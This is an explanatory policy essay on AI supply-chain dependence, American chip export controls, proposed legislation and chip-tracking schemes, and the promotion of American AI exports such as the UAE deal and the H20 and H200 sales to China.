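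A country can host data centres that foreign companies control. Hawkins and colleagues therefore ask separately how much compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own it, and which country's companies supplied the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examines the ownership of 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48 per cent of them, weighted by investment. A government that cites its local data centres as proof of independence may be counting many whose operators must obey American law.

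Several governments plan for foreign supply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares five countries in a study of sovereign AI, meaning a state's control over some or all of the chips, data centres, data and models it relies on. The 2025 American AI Action Plan aims to reduce dependence on foreign supply chains and to sell complete American AI systems abroad. India is investing in its own compute and language models while relying on American clouds and chips. *Sovereign AI* (2025) puts the budget of the IndiaAI Mission at about $1.14 billion. Singapore treats interdependence as a strength and proposes in its strategy to "pool resources among the like-minded". France supports European cloud capacity but still buys American chips.

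Other examples include a 2025 European Commission report that calls for less dependence on outside providers of AI and cloud services, and Britain's June 2026 AI Hardware Plan, which *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites. According to Chatham House, a London think tank, dozens of countries now have sovereign AI strategies.

National policies no longer ignore foreign dependence, at least in the larger economies. However, *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) observes that governments increasingly cite domestic models, public compute and locally hosted clouds as evidence of sovereignty. These assets do not show whether a country could switch suppliers, since contracts and proprietary software make switching costly and an export control can remove an option with little warning. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the "sovereignty" products of Nvidia, Microsoft,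 Google, Amazon and OpenAI increase local control but often rearrange a customer's dependence. For example, a ministry may run its own data centre and still need Nvidia for replacement chips.

A plan for losing a supplier would have to cover how long stocks would last, which services would move to other hardware and who would pay. The claim that most strategies lack such a plan is plausible but unproven, because the content studies were not designed to count how many have one.

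### From trade dependence to chokepoints

The theory behind the argument comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which discusses Nazi Germany's trade with Eastern Europe. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) quotes his definition of dependence as the part of a country's well-being that is "in the power of its trading partners to take away". If a small country sells most of its exports to one large neighbour, ending this trade would hurt the small country far more than the large one. The large country can use that difference to get its way without stopping the trade. Hirschman also proposed a measure of how concentrated a country's trade is, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index is partly named after him.

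A state can also use trade to make itself harder to pressure, by building up stocks and shifting its purchases towards reliable partners. Hirschman called this the "supply effect". In an essay on interest.co.nz, Eichengreen sees the same behaviour today in rare-earth stockpiles and efforts to become self-sufficient in chips.

Hirschman's analysis mostly concerns pairs of trading partners. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, study networks, in which a state can put pressure on a company it does no business with. They open with the American decision in 2018 to reimpose sanctions on Iran. Many of the penalties applied to foreign firms that might have no presence in the United States, and they worked largely because those firms needed a financial system centered on the United States.

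Networks tend to develop hubs because newcomers join the system everyone else already uses. One example is SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment instructions. European and American banks set it up in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by one New York bank. In 1977 about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. By 2016 it had around 11,000 members in more than 200 countries, and a bank without access to it had no good alternative. The founders wanted cheaper and safer messages, but governments could also use the system for sanctions.

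According to Farrell and Newman, a state can use a hub to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") or to learn what they are doing from the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). To do either, the state needs physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can give orders to the companies running it. The United States and its allies met both conditions for SWIFT. For the internet, the United States had laws and agencies for collecting data from American companies but none for making them cut other countries off.

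The AI chip controls fit this account well. The foreign direct product rule gives the United States legal authority over chips made in Taiwan, and BIS is the institution that uses it. For rented compute, the institutional part was missing until the rule of November 2026. American companies already dominated the cloud market, but BIS had no general way to stop Chinese customers from renting compute. The rule also requires suppliers to report certain chip shipments, which gives BIS a modest version of the panopticon effect.

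A list of an importing country's direct suppliers understates its exposure to export controls. A Brazilian company that buys servers from a Taiwanese factory can lose that supply because of a decision in Washington.

### Which dependencies need a government

No government can prepare to lose everything it imports. Ding and Dafoe offer a way to choose, which they write as a formula:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

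Importance is the asset's economic or military value. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the decision-makers, so companies or military services left to themselves will handle the asset badly. Nationalization here means the degree to which the externality helps or harms one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership.

The factors are multiplied, so an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. Machine guns are important to an army, but they need no special attention from national leaders because most countries can easily make or buy them. Basic medical research greatly benefits people who did not pay for it, but the benefits also spread to rival countries.

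Dependence on a few foreign suppliers creates an externality because a company that buys from them bears only part of the damage if they stop selling. For gallium, the estimated American loss from a Chinese cutoff is more than twenty times what buyers pay for the imports, which suggests how much of the damage could fall on others. A buyer that stockpiles more pays the full cost of storage but shares the benefit with other firms, so buyers will probably stockpile less than would be best for the country.

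Ding and Dafoe identify two other kinds of externality. "Cumulative" assets, such as aircraft engines, have such high barriers to entry that private firms invest too little in them. "Infrastructure" assets, such as railways, benefit many industries that do not pay for them. Ding and Dafoe consider the infrastructure quality the most important one for AI, and in 2021 they thought dependence was getting a disproportionate share of the attention. This is nearly the opposite of the complaint that governments neglect foreign suppliers. The two views differ partly because Ding and Dafoe were writing mainly about the American debate over denying China hardware, while the complaint also covers importing countries. But their point applies to importers too, since a country with a secure supply of chips gains little if its firms and public offices do not use AI well.

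American policy in the 1980s shows how easily governments misjudge dependence. In 1986 the United States labelled the whole machine tool industry strategic and negotiated limits on exports from Japan and other countries. Many of these tools were standard products with many makers, and new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain were already reducing American reliance on Japan. The limits held those suppliers back. Two years later Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets, announced that it was closing. Military planners had overlooked the company, and because it was American, a review of foreign suppliers alone would have missed it too.

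Pursuing one strategic interest can also undermine another. When Ding and Dafoe wrote, American firms held about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Restricting sales to China exploits its dependence on these firms, but the lost orders can help European and Japanese competitors build a lead. Ding and Dafoe add that identifying an asset as strategic does not by itself justify subsidising it, because governments often pick badly and lobbyists capture the money.

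### What a fallback is worth

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models the relation between dependence and power mathematically. The model has a dominant supplier, called the hegemon, and many other countries, which first decide how far to support domestic alternatives and restrict the hegemon's products. The hegemon then makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer of continued access in exchange for concessions, which can be payments, trade restrictions or political concessions.

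A firm accepts only if it is at least as well off as it would be without access. If V is the value of having access, V₀ the value of the best alternative and T the cost of the demands, the firm accepts when:

V − T ≥ V₀

The hegemon can therefore demand at most V − V₀. If access is worth V = 100 and the best alternative is worth V₀ = 70, the hegemon can demand concessions worth up to 30. If the buyer's government creates a fallback worth 85, the limit drops to 15. The buyer benefits even if it never uses the fallback.

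Fallbacks cost something to create, however. If this one costs 10, the buyer ends up with 85 − 10 = 75, which is 5 more than before, and the hegemon gets 15 less. Together they lose 10, because the hegemon's demand only moves value from one to the other, while creating the fallback uses real resources.

| Case | Buyer keeps | Hegemon gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best alternative worth 70 | 70 | 30 | 100 |
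| Fallback worth 85, at a cost of 10 | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| No new fallback, hegemon promises to demand at most 24 | 76 | 24 | 100 |

In the model, a hegemon can also gain by limiting its own power, as the last row shows. If the buyer believes the hegemon's promise to do so, it has no reason to spend 10 on a fallback, and both sides do better than they would with one. But once the buyer has given up the fallback, the hegemon could break its promise and demand 30. Clayton and colleagues suggest that international organisations can make such promises credible, and interpret the liberal trading order partly in this way.

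The losses grow when many countries protect themselves at once. The model's main example is payment systems, which become more useful as more people join. Each country that leaves the common system makes it worse for the others, but a government that considers only its own interests ignores that harm. In the simplest version of the model, every country bans the hegemon's service and relies on its own, and all of them end up worse off than if there had been no threats or need for protection. Clayton and colleagues call this result stark, and their more general model predicts only a tendency in that direction.

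The waste from duplicating AI supply chains varies by input. Advanced chip plants are so expensive that building a separate one for each country would waste enormous sums. Recovering gallium at existing alumina plants would waste much less.

The model also gives a reason to think that modest protection can go a long way. Power rises steeply as a supplier approaches full control of an input, and Clayton and colleagues stress the difference between controlling 95 per cent and 85 per cent. The standard formula for the kind of production function they use shows why. If a supplier with a share s of the buyer's spending on an input disappears, the cost of obtaining the same benefit from the remaining suppliers is multiplied by:

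(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can switch between suppliers. With σ = 5, losing a supplier with a 95 per cent share raises the cost by 111 per cent. The increase is 61 per cent if the supplier's share is 85 per cent, and 41 per cent if it is 75 per cent. The first ten points of diversification therefore reduce the cost increase by 50 percentage points, and the next ten reduce it by only 20.

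The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand without raising their prices, which is unrealistic in the first months after a cutoff. It still supports Clayton and colleagues' conclusion that countries could gain much of the available security by diversifying a few inputs, with little overall fragmentation. They find that American power comes largely from financial services and Chinese power almost entirely from manufacturing. Their estimates cover whole sectors and do not isolate the power from a single product such as an AI chip.

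A government that prepares only for demands made to itself may overlook threats made to firms in its country. In a June 2026 paper, Clayton and colleagues explain why a hegemon may prefer to threaten firms. A firm considers only its own costs when it decides whether to comply, and these may be much smaller than what its compliance is worth to the hegemon. A data centre operator in Malaysia, for instance, might drop its Chinese customers to keep its supply of Nvidia chips, whatever the Malaysian government thinks.

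### When concentration gives little power

One objection is that a large market share is not the same as power. Hirschman came to doubt his early theory and criticized it in *Beyond asymmetry* (1978). Farrell and Newman's conditions also rule out many cases. Oil is vital, but they note that it has too many sellers for any single point to control the market. A state with a dominant company may lack the laws to direct it, or may share control with others. The Dutch government, for example, shares control over who gets ASML's machines with the United States, because the machines contain American parts.

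Countries can also develop substitutes under pressure. Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives. The British blockade cut off these imports, but Germany developed synthetic nitrogen, without which it might have lost the war much earlier. An analyst using a concentration index in 1913 would have recognised Germany's dependence but underestimated how long a blockade would take to work.

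The objection is sound, but it only limits the argument. A government can use high concentration to identify which inputs to examine, but it then has to find out who has legal authority over the supplier and how long a replacement would take. The American controls show that this authority exists for the most advanced chips.

Another objection is that dependence is mutual. Political scientists in the liberal tradition, such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, have long argued that trade makes countries vulnerable to each other and so discourages coercion. In the AI supply chain, Nvidia needs TSMC, TSMC needs ASML, ASML needs American components, and American electronics firms need Chinese gallium. Chatham House concludes that even the United States and China cannot become fully self-sufficient in AI.

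Farrell and Newman reply that networks become more unequal as they grow, so two countries can depend on each other to different degrees. The model by Clayton and colleagues helps show when each side is right. It assumes that each firm under threat is so small that the hegemon loses nothing by cutting it off. This is reasonable for a Kenyan start-up that rents American compute, but not for China, which is among the largest markets for chipmaking equipment and can withhold minerals in return. Mutual dependence therefore protects large economies much better than small ones, so small economies have more reason to plan for a cutoff.

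### The cost to other countries

In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) objects to measures that some governments take in the name of protecting themselves, such as shutting foreign firms out of subsidies for high-speed computing, requiring local content in AI products and restricting chip exports. Aaronson argues that such measures may break the trade principle that governments should not discriminate between foreign competitors. Some may also be "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, a term the economist Joan Robinson used in the 1930s for policies that benefit one country at the expense of the rest. Aaronson calls the American effort to limit China's access to chips, data and capital an extreme example.

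Aaronson thinks these policies mostly help countries that already have the largest technology firms. Poorer countries cannot match those countries' spending and may find it harder to build AI for their own needs. Aaronson also expects governments to trust each other less. The article describes its cases as selective and incomplete, so it shows that such policies exist but not how much trade they have prevented. According to the article, most countries have not adopted them.

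Governments can plan for dependence on foreign suppliers without discriminating against them. For example, a government can add a second foreign supplier, which increases trade, rather than require its ministries to buy local chips, which reduces it. But Aaronson points out that privacy laws can distort trade even when nobody intends them to. By 2024 the European Union had recognised only fifteen other jurisdictions as protecting personal data well enough for it to flow there freely. Governments can also stretch the privacy and national security exceptions in trade agreements to cover ordinary protectionism.

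The dispute over European cloud services shows how hard it can be to decide how much control security requires. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many countries now insist on full operational control of the clouds they use, and some on majority local ownership. CSIS, a Washington think tank, thinks these demands go well beyond what strong security requires. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) argues that Europe should not exclude providers by nationality, because the American-led supply chain is the only one that currently supports the most advanced AI. It recommends faster permits for data centres, a larger electricity grid and deeper capital markets instead.

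Foreign-facing AI policy can't be sharply separated from domestic policies such as expanding the grid. A guaranteed supply of chips is of limited use to a country that cannot connect a data centre to the grid for years. But a larger grid does not protect the country from a foreign government that blocks the chips. The International Center for Law & Economics accepts this risk because it expects Europe to remain inside the American-led system.

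## The case for denying China computing power

American officials, companies and analysts disagree about how the United States should use its position in the AI supply chain. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) draws on dozens of interviews to sort their views into three strategies. Control means keeping the most advanced chips and models within a small club of allies. Diffusion means exporting them as fast and as widely as possible, so that other countries come to rely on American technology. Leverage means trading access for concessions, such as security rules for data centres or a vote at the United Nations. Winter-Levy calls these groupings crude, and many people combine the strategies.

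The club in this account leaves out India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Most people now asking Congress for tighter controls have the narrower aim of keeping computing power from China. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026), a fellow at the Hudson Institute think tank, told the Senate banking committee that the United States should "export confidently to allies and trusted partners" while denying China chips, cloud access, chipmaking machines and stolen models. This position combines controls on China with something close to diffusion elsewhere.

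### Why a lead in compute might matter

American export controls once aimed to keep rivals only a couple of generations behind. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies*, rejected this "sliding scale" three weeks before BIS issued its first general AI chip rule. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Companies could previously sell a product once something better had replaced it, but under the new aim even an older chip is a problem if it is better than China's own, because selling it would narrow the lead. This is why Feith also objects to sales of older chips such as Nvidia's H20 and H200.

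The argument starts with scale. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2, and thinks another ten-thousandfold increase is possible by 2030. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Training each model in that time would take:

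GPT-4: 2 × 10²⁵ / (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 5,900 H100s

Largest possible model in 2030: 2 × 10²⁹ / (3.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 59 million H100s

A smuggling network can collect a few thousand chips, but not tens of millions. If training runs keep growing at their current pace, the controls can keep China from the AI frontier despite some smuggling. Belfield warns that the case weakens if larger runs stop producing better models, or if developers find ways to train with much less compute.

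The case also depends on China being unable to make enough good chips itself. Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. In January, a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, quoted Chinese AI leaders to a House committee, including Lin Junyang of Alibaba, who gave a Chinese company at most a 20 per cent chance of leading the world in AI within five years because of the compute gap (FDD, 2026). Executives gain little from sounding weak in front of American rivals, though they may have been trying to persuade Beijing to let them import more chips.

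Belfield compares the number of suppliers in AI and nuclear technology. Each item on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Those AI manufacturers are all in the United States or countries friendly to it.

Finally, the lead has to be worth having. Feith points to Israel's strikes on individual Iranian commanders in 2025 and to Ukraine's drone attack on aircraft deep inside Russia. Both show the value of precise targeting, but neither obviously depended on the largest AI models. Feith's other example, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, is better evidence because Mythos is a frontier model.

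Engineers and economists can test the claims about scale, chips and suppliers, but whether allied governments will act together and whether the world is safer with America far ahead are political questions. The case also depends heavily on how quickly AI will advance and spread. Winter-Levy finds that supporters of control often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, which would make even a short delay for China valuable. People who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, see little point in such a delay.

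Some supporters of export controls worry more about how many powers compete than about which one wins. They argue that a race among three or four powers would leave each less time for testing and safeguards than a race between two. This is a reason to keep the largest data centres out of the Gulf as well as China. Limiting the number of competitors would not ease the race between the United States and China, which the controls could intensify.

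### Chips, machines, cloud services or models

Supporters of export controls disagree about where to apply them. In *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire (2025) calls controls on chipmaking machines the "single most decisive leverage point" in the technology competition with China. McGuire, who worked on export controls at the White House, argues that a ban on selling AI chips is useful only while China cannot make equivalent chips. Controls on the machines can extend that period.

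Controls on chipmaking tools may also be the hardest for China to overcome. Chinese toolmakers had only 14 per cent of their home market in 2023. McGuire estimates that a plant using only Chinese machines could probably make chips no more advanced than those first sold in 2004. ASML's chief executive said in late 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years from matching the company's best machines. A year later, news emerged of a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen. Business Standard (2026) reports that China still struggles to copy the precision optics, so the prototype does not refute his estimate. It is, however, a reason to plan for less than 15 years.

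Machine controls are weaker than chip controls in one respect, because a lithography machine already in China can keep working, whereas AI chips go out of date within a few years and need replacing. Chinese companies bought 90 of ASML's immersion machines, the best kind below EUV, in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire therefore wants to stop foreign engineers from servicing machines in advanced Chinese plants. American engineers are already barred from doing this, but at the time of the testimony ASML and other firms from allied countries still had staff on site, including at Huawei's facilities. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its ASML machines running without this help. Chinese toolmakers can also replace many American components with Japanese ones, so McGuire wants controls on the Japanese components too.

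McGuire would even ban exports to China of all machines that process 300-millimetre wafers, the size that advanced plants use. Plants also make many ordinary chips on these wafers, so the ban would slow China's production of chips for cars and household appliances, which McGuire counts as a benefit. Ball (2025), in *Export Control Loopholes*, leaves that question to Congress but also supports tighter controls on chipmaking machines. Ball, who helped draft the 2025 American AI Action Plan, is less sure about banning exports of finished chips, because Nvidia and AMD could then lose the worldwide base of software developers that supports their lead.

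Ball notes that China depends on ASML's immersion machines to make both its AI processors and its high-bandwidth memory, so a ban on the machines would limit both. McGuire would also add CXMT, a large Chinese memory maker, to the Entity List.

Controls on chipmaking machines do nothing about chips that Chinese companies already own, smuggle or rent. Restricting finished chips and cloud access should therefore be the priority for someone who expects decisive breakthroughs by 2028, and restricting machines for someone planning for 2035. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, quoted in IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), complained that adversaries get around the controls "by simply renting what they can't buy". His Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspicious customers. The November rule on remote access goes much further, although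 Nanos, Patel and Sherman point out in *No Red Flags* (2026) that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

Hardware controls also cannot stop distillation, in which a developer asks a rival's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Feith wants the government to identify foreign companies that do this without permission and to warn the American developers. Feith regards all these measures as complementary, but BIS still has to divide its attention among them. Feith wants Congress to examine the agency's staff and technical expertise.

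### The bills before Congress

Congress was close to adopting much of this programme in December 2026. The final House text of the annual defence bill, released on 8 December, includes three export control measures: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The House had yet to vote on 9 December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate banking committee, had approved the measures the week before, around the time the committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive about chip smuggling. They could still be dropped, since Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure removed from the defence bill in 2025.

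The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, for at least 18 months. The Trump administration already says it will not allow such sales. A law would prevent BIS from changing course through its licensing policy, as the agency did for the H200.

The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking machines. In April, a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) considered a version, H.R. 8170, that would give officials 90 days to identify "key chokepoint" machines and plants. McGuire considers the December version softer than the original (quoted in Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*), but it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced machines that China can now buy.

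McGuire says the defence bill would order the Commerce Department to require a licence for remote access to AI chips, although the Remote Access Security Act is not among the three measures listed by the Business Times. BIS already requires such a licence under its November rule, so the bill would mainly make that policy harder for a later administration to drop. Explicit backing from Congress could also help BIS defend its authority over rented compute if companies challenge it.

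The Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced chips to build in ways to detect diversion. Feith's case for it rests on an estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Customs officers cannot easily follow a server through several resellers, but its chips could help show where it is.

Belfield describes the best-developed method. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time t limits the distance d between them:

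d ≤ c × t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second, and the division by 2 accounts for the return trip. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. If someone has moved the chip to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, the reply takes at least 25 milliseconds. (Belfield mentions a delay of a few microseconds, which is far too short for such distances.)

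A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the test is harder to fool than a GPS tracker. A slow reply is weaker evidence because the network may be congested. The method also fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another device. A smuggled chip that stays offline sends no reply, so its maker would know something was wrong but could not switch the chip off without a remote lock.

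### Chips as the basis of a non-proliferation treaty

Belfield would instead use control of chips to gain leverage, in Winter-Levy's terms, over how countries regulate frontier AI. Under a proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import large numbers of the best AI chips only if an International AI Agency had found that the country regulates frontier AI safely. The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to states that do not comply with international safeguards.

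The first step would be a registry of advanced chips and their owners. Belfield thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Inspectors would then check a random sample of chips. If a share f of a company's registered chips is missing, the chance that n random checks find at least one missing chip is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 10 per cent of the chips are missing, 30 checks have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. This supports Belfield's view that inspectors would not need to see every chip, provided they can choose freely which ones to check. Later, chips would carry location checks and perhaps locks that stop them from working without regular approval. Members could then withhold new chips from a country that broke the rules, and its existing chips would soon be out of date.

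Belfield expects three objections: more smuggling, resentment among countries without access and greater hostility from China. Belfield's reply that smuggling was small and insignificant is outdated. The estimate Feith cites would make smuggled chips about a third of China's computing power. On resentment, Belfield mainly replies that worldwide controls already exist and will probably continue. This may be true, but it gives Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates no reason to regard the arrangement as fair.

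The reply about China is better. China has no way to regain access to the best chips under current controls, but could do so under the agreement in return for verified safety measures. This promise conflicts with Sullivan's aim of keeping the largest possible lead, because a government with that aim has no reason to sell China advanced chips, however carefully China regulates its models. American leaders would have to give up part of the case for controls before Beijing could believe the offer.

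### Retaliation and allied consent

China can retaliate against the controls in ways that hurt the United States. Feith reports that the Trump administration shelved its rule on subsidiaries of listed companies after Beijing threatened to retaliate. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reports that Beijing called the three chip measures a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers first added them to the defence bill in July 2026. Feith answers the related objection that controls push China towards self-reliance by noting that Beijing pursued this goal long before the chip rules, but this does not address the threat to withhold minerals. Feith's proposals on Chinese parts in American data centres mainly address sabotage, so withstanding retaliation would also require the stockpiles and alternative refineries described earlier.

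Allies object that Washington wants to decide what their companies may sell. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, planned to lobby against the MATCH Act in Washington the week the defence bill was released, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Chinese customers provide about a fifth of ASML's revenue. The European trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

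McGuire replies that years of negotiation have left large gaps and that allied companies have profited from them. Between 2022 and 2024, ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American toolmakers could not supply. McGuire would therefore apply the foreign direct product rule to allies and exempt each one once its controls match those of the United States. Washington used this approach to build the coalition against Russia in 2022. Ball would try diplomacy first and use the rule if talks fail soon.

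The threat is credible because advanced machines contain chips that nobody can make without American technology. But Russia is a weaker precedent than it seems, because many European governments wanted to punish it for invading Ukraine, whereas the Dutch government opposes the MATCH Act. Washington may be able to force the Netherlands to stop a sale, but it also needs Dutch officials to inspect exporters, share intelligence and pursue companies that cheat. Those officials have less reason to do this well for a policy their government has tried to block.

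## The case for selling American AI abroad

Supporters of exports also want to preserve the American lead in AI, but they think selling abroad does more to protect it than refusing to sell. They argue that customers who build on American chips and software tend to stay with them, and that their orders pay for research into the next generation. If the US government blocks a sale, a rival gets the order, along with money and experience that help it catch up.

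The claim that buyers stay is strongest for chips. Programmers have spent more than a decade writing AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving that software to a Huawei chip takes time and often new code. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, said in July 2025 that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", meaning everything an AI service needs, from chips to applications. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes a similar argument about the rest of the world, calling a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would push other countries towards America's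 rivals.

These statements support selling both to allies and undecided countries and to China, but the United States could do one without the other. Feith favours selling to allies and undecided countries while banning sales to China. Every chip sold to China adds to its computing power, while Nvidia servers in a Brazilian ministry do so only if someone diverts them or rents them to Chinese users. The threat from rivals also differs, because Huawei has to compete for a Brazilian order, but the Chinese government can steer its own companies towards Huawei whatever Washington allows.

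### The American AI Exports Program

An executive order issued with the Action Plan gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 21 October 2025, to set up an American AI Exports Program. New Lines Institute's *Tech Stack Diplomacy* traces the idea partly to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who had watched American companies struggle to compete with Huawei in telecommunications during the first Trump administration.

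Companies apply to the programme as a consortium, and the Commerce Department chooses which proposals to support. A "full-stack" package has to include:

- chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services, with a statement of how far they are made in the United States
- systems for preparing and labelling data
- AI models
- security measures for the models and systems
- applications for particular uses, such as education, health care or farming

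A government with few specialists could then order a capability, such as a tutoring service for schools, without working out which chips and networks it needs.

Leicht's *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* makes the most developed case for the programme. China cannot yet make enough chips to export a comparable package in volume, so American firms have a few years to win customers first. Private cloud companies will build most of the world's data centres anyway, wherever they see enough demand, but Leicht expects them to neglect smaller markets and public uses such as government services and research. Official promotion could bring those deals forward, but Leicht thinks it should not subsidise projects that will never be profitable.

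The buyer pays for most of a package, but American agencies can offer loans, guarantees and insurance. The main agencies are the Export-Import Bank and the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), which invests in poorer countries. Leicht, writing before the programme began, thought both were already overstretched and doubted that Congress would give them much more. China has often made its infrastructure exports cheap enough to be an obvious choice, and matching those prices would be expensive.

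Many buyers also want something other than a full stack. Some governments ask for chips they can run without an American operator, or for enough chips to train a frontier model, which Leicht considers a poor use of their money. If American firms agree, these customers may be disappointed and turn to China later, but if the firms insist on the full stack, they may sell little now. Leicht suggests supplying general-purpose models that local firms can build on and leaving out the applications, because many governments do not yet know which ones they need.

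The programme's success will be hard to measure. Companies such as OpenAI already sell packages of data centres and models to foreign governments, so a signed contract would not show that the deal depended on official help.

### Chips for the Gulf

The best-known American package deal, with the United Arab Emirates, is older than the programme. The two governments announced it in May 2025. New Lines Institute describes a ten-square-mile campus that will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building and OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The UAE will also make ChatGPT available nationwide. Nvidia may supply up to 500,000 advanced chips a year. If each has the same total processing performance (TPP) as a B200, a year's supply compares with the Diffusion Rule's cap for a second-tier country as follows:

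500,000 × 36,000 / 790,000,000 ≈ 23

One year of deliveries could therefore be 23 times what the UAE could have imported under its whole basic cap.

In return, the UAE promised to tighten its rules against diversion and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. G42 had already given up its Chinese holdings after years of American pressure. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 and plans to spend another $13.7 billion in the UAE by 2029.

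Licences have been for smaller amounts than the headline figure. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

The New Lines Institute doubts that the UAE has tied itself to American technology and warns that the United States may be equipping a future competitor. G42 works with American firms, but state-funded institutions still use Chinese models. Researchers at an Emirati university built the K2 Think model on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5, trained it on chips from the American firm Cerebras and released it through G42's data centres. Alibaba has opened a data centre in the country, and Huawei supplies much of its 5G network.

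The UAE's K2 Think is good evidence that customers for American chips don't have to use American models. Even Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on the Chinese model Qwen for customer service because it is fast and cheap. But neither example shows that the UAE would replace its Nvidia chips with Huawei's. The claim that buyers stay with American suppliers looks sound for hardware but much weaker for models, because developers can often switch models with little new code.

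### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after BIS tightened its chip controls in October 2023. In April 2025 BIS told the company it needed a licence to sell even this chip there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. Three months later the government reversed its decision, and Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences.

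In August, President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed chips. This arrangement was legally doubtful, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also raised little money. Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025.

Lutnick had defended the H20 sales partly by saying that the chip was only Nvidia's fourth-best. On 8 December 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance. The decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

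Officials also seem to have thought that Huawei was catching up. A letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on China (2025) cites a press report that the White House had compared Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system with Nvidia's NVL72 and found that they performed equally well. However, Huawei's system contains 384 AI chips and Nvidia's only 72, so equal performance would mean that each Huawei chip contributes about 19 per cent as much as an Nvidia chip. The comparison therefore supports the sales only if Huawei can make chips in very large numbers.

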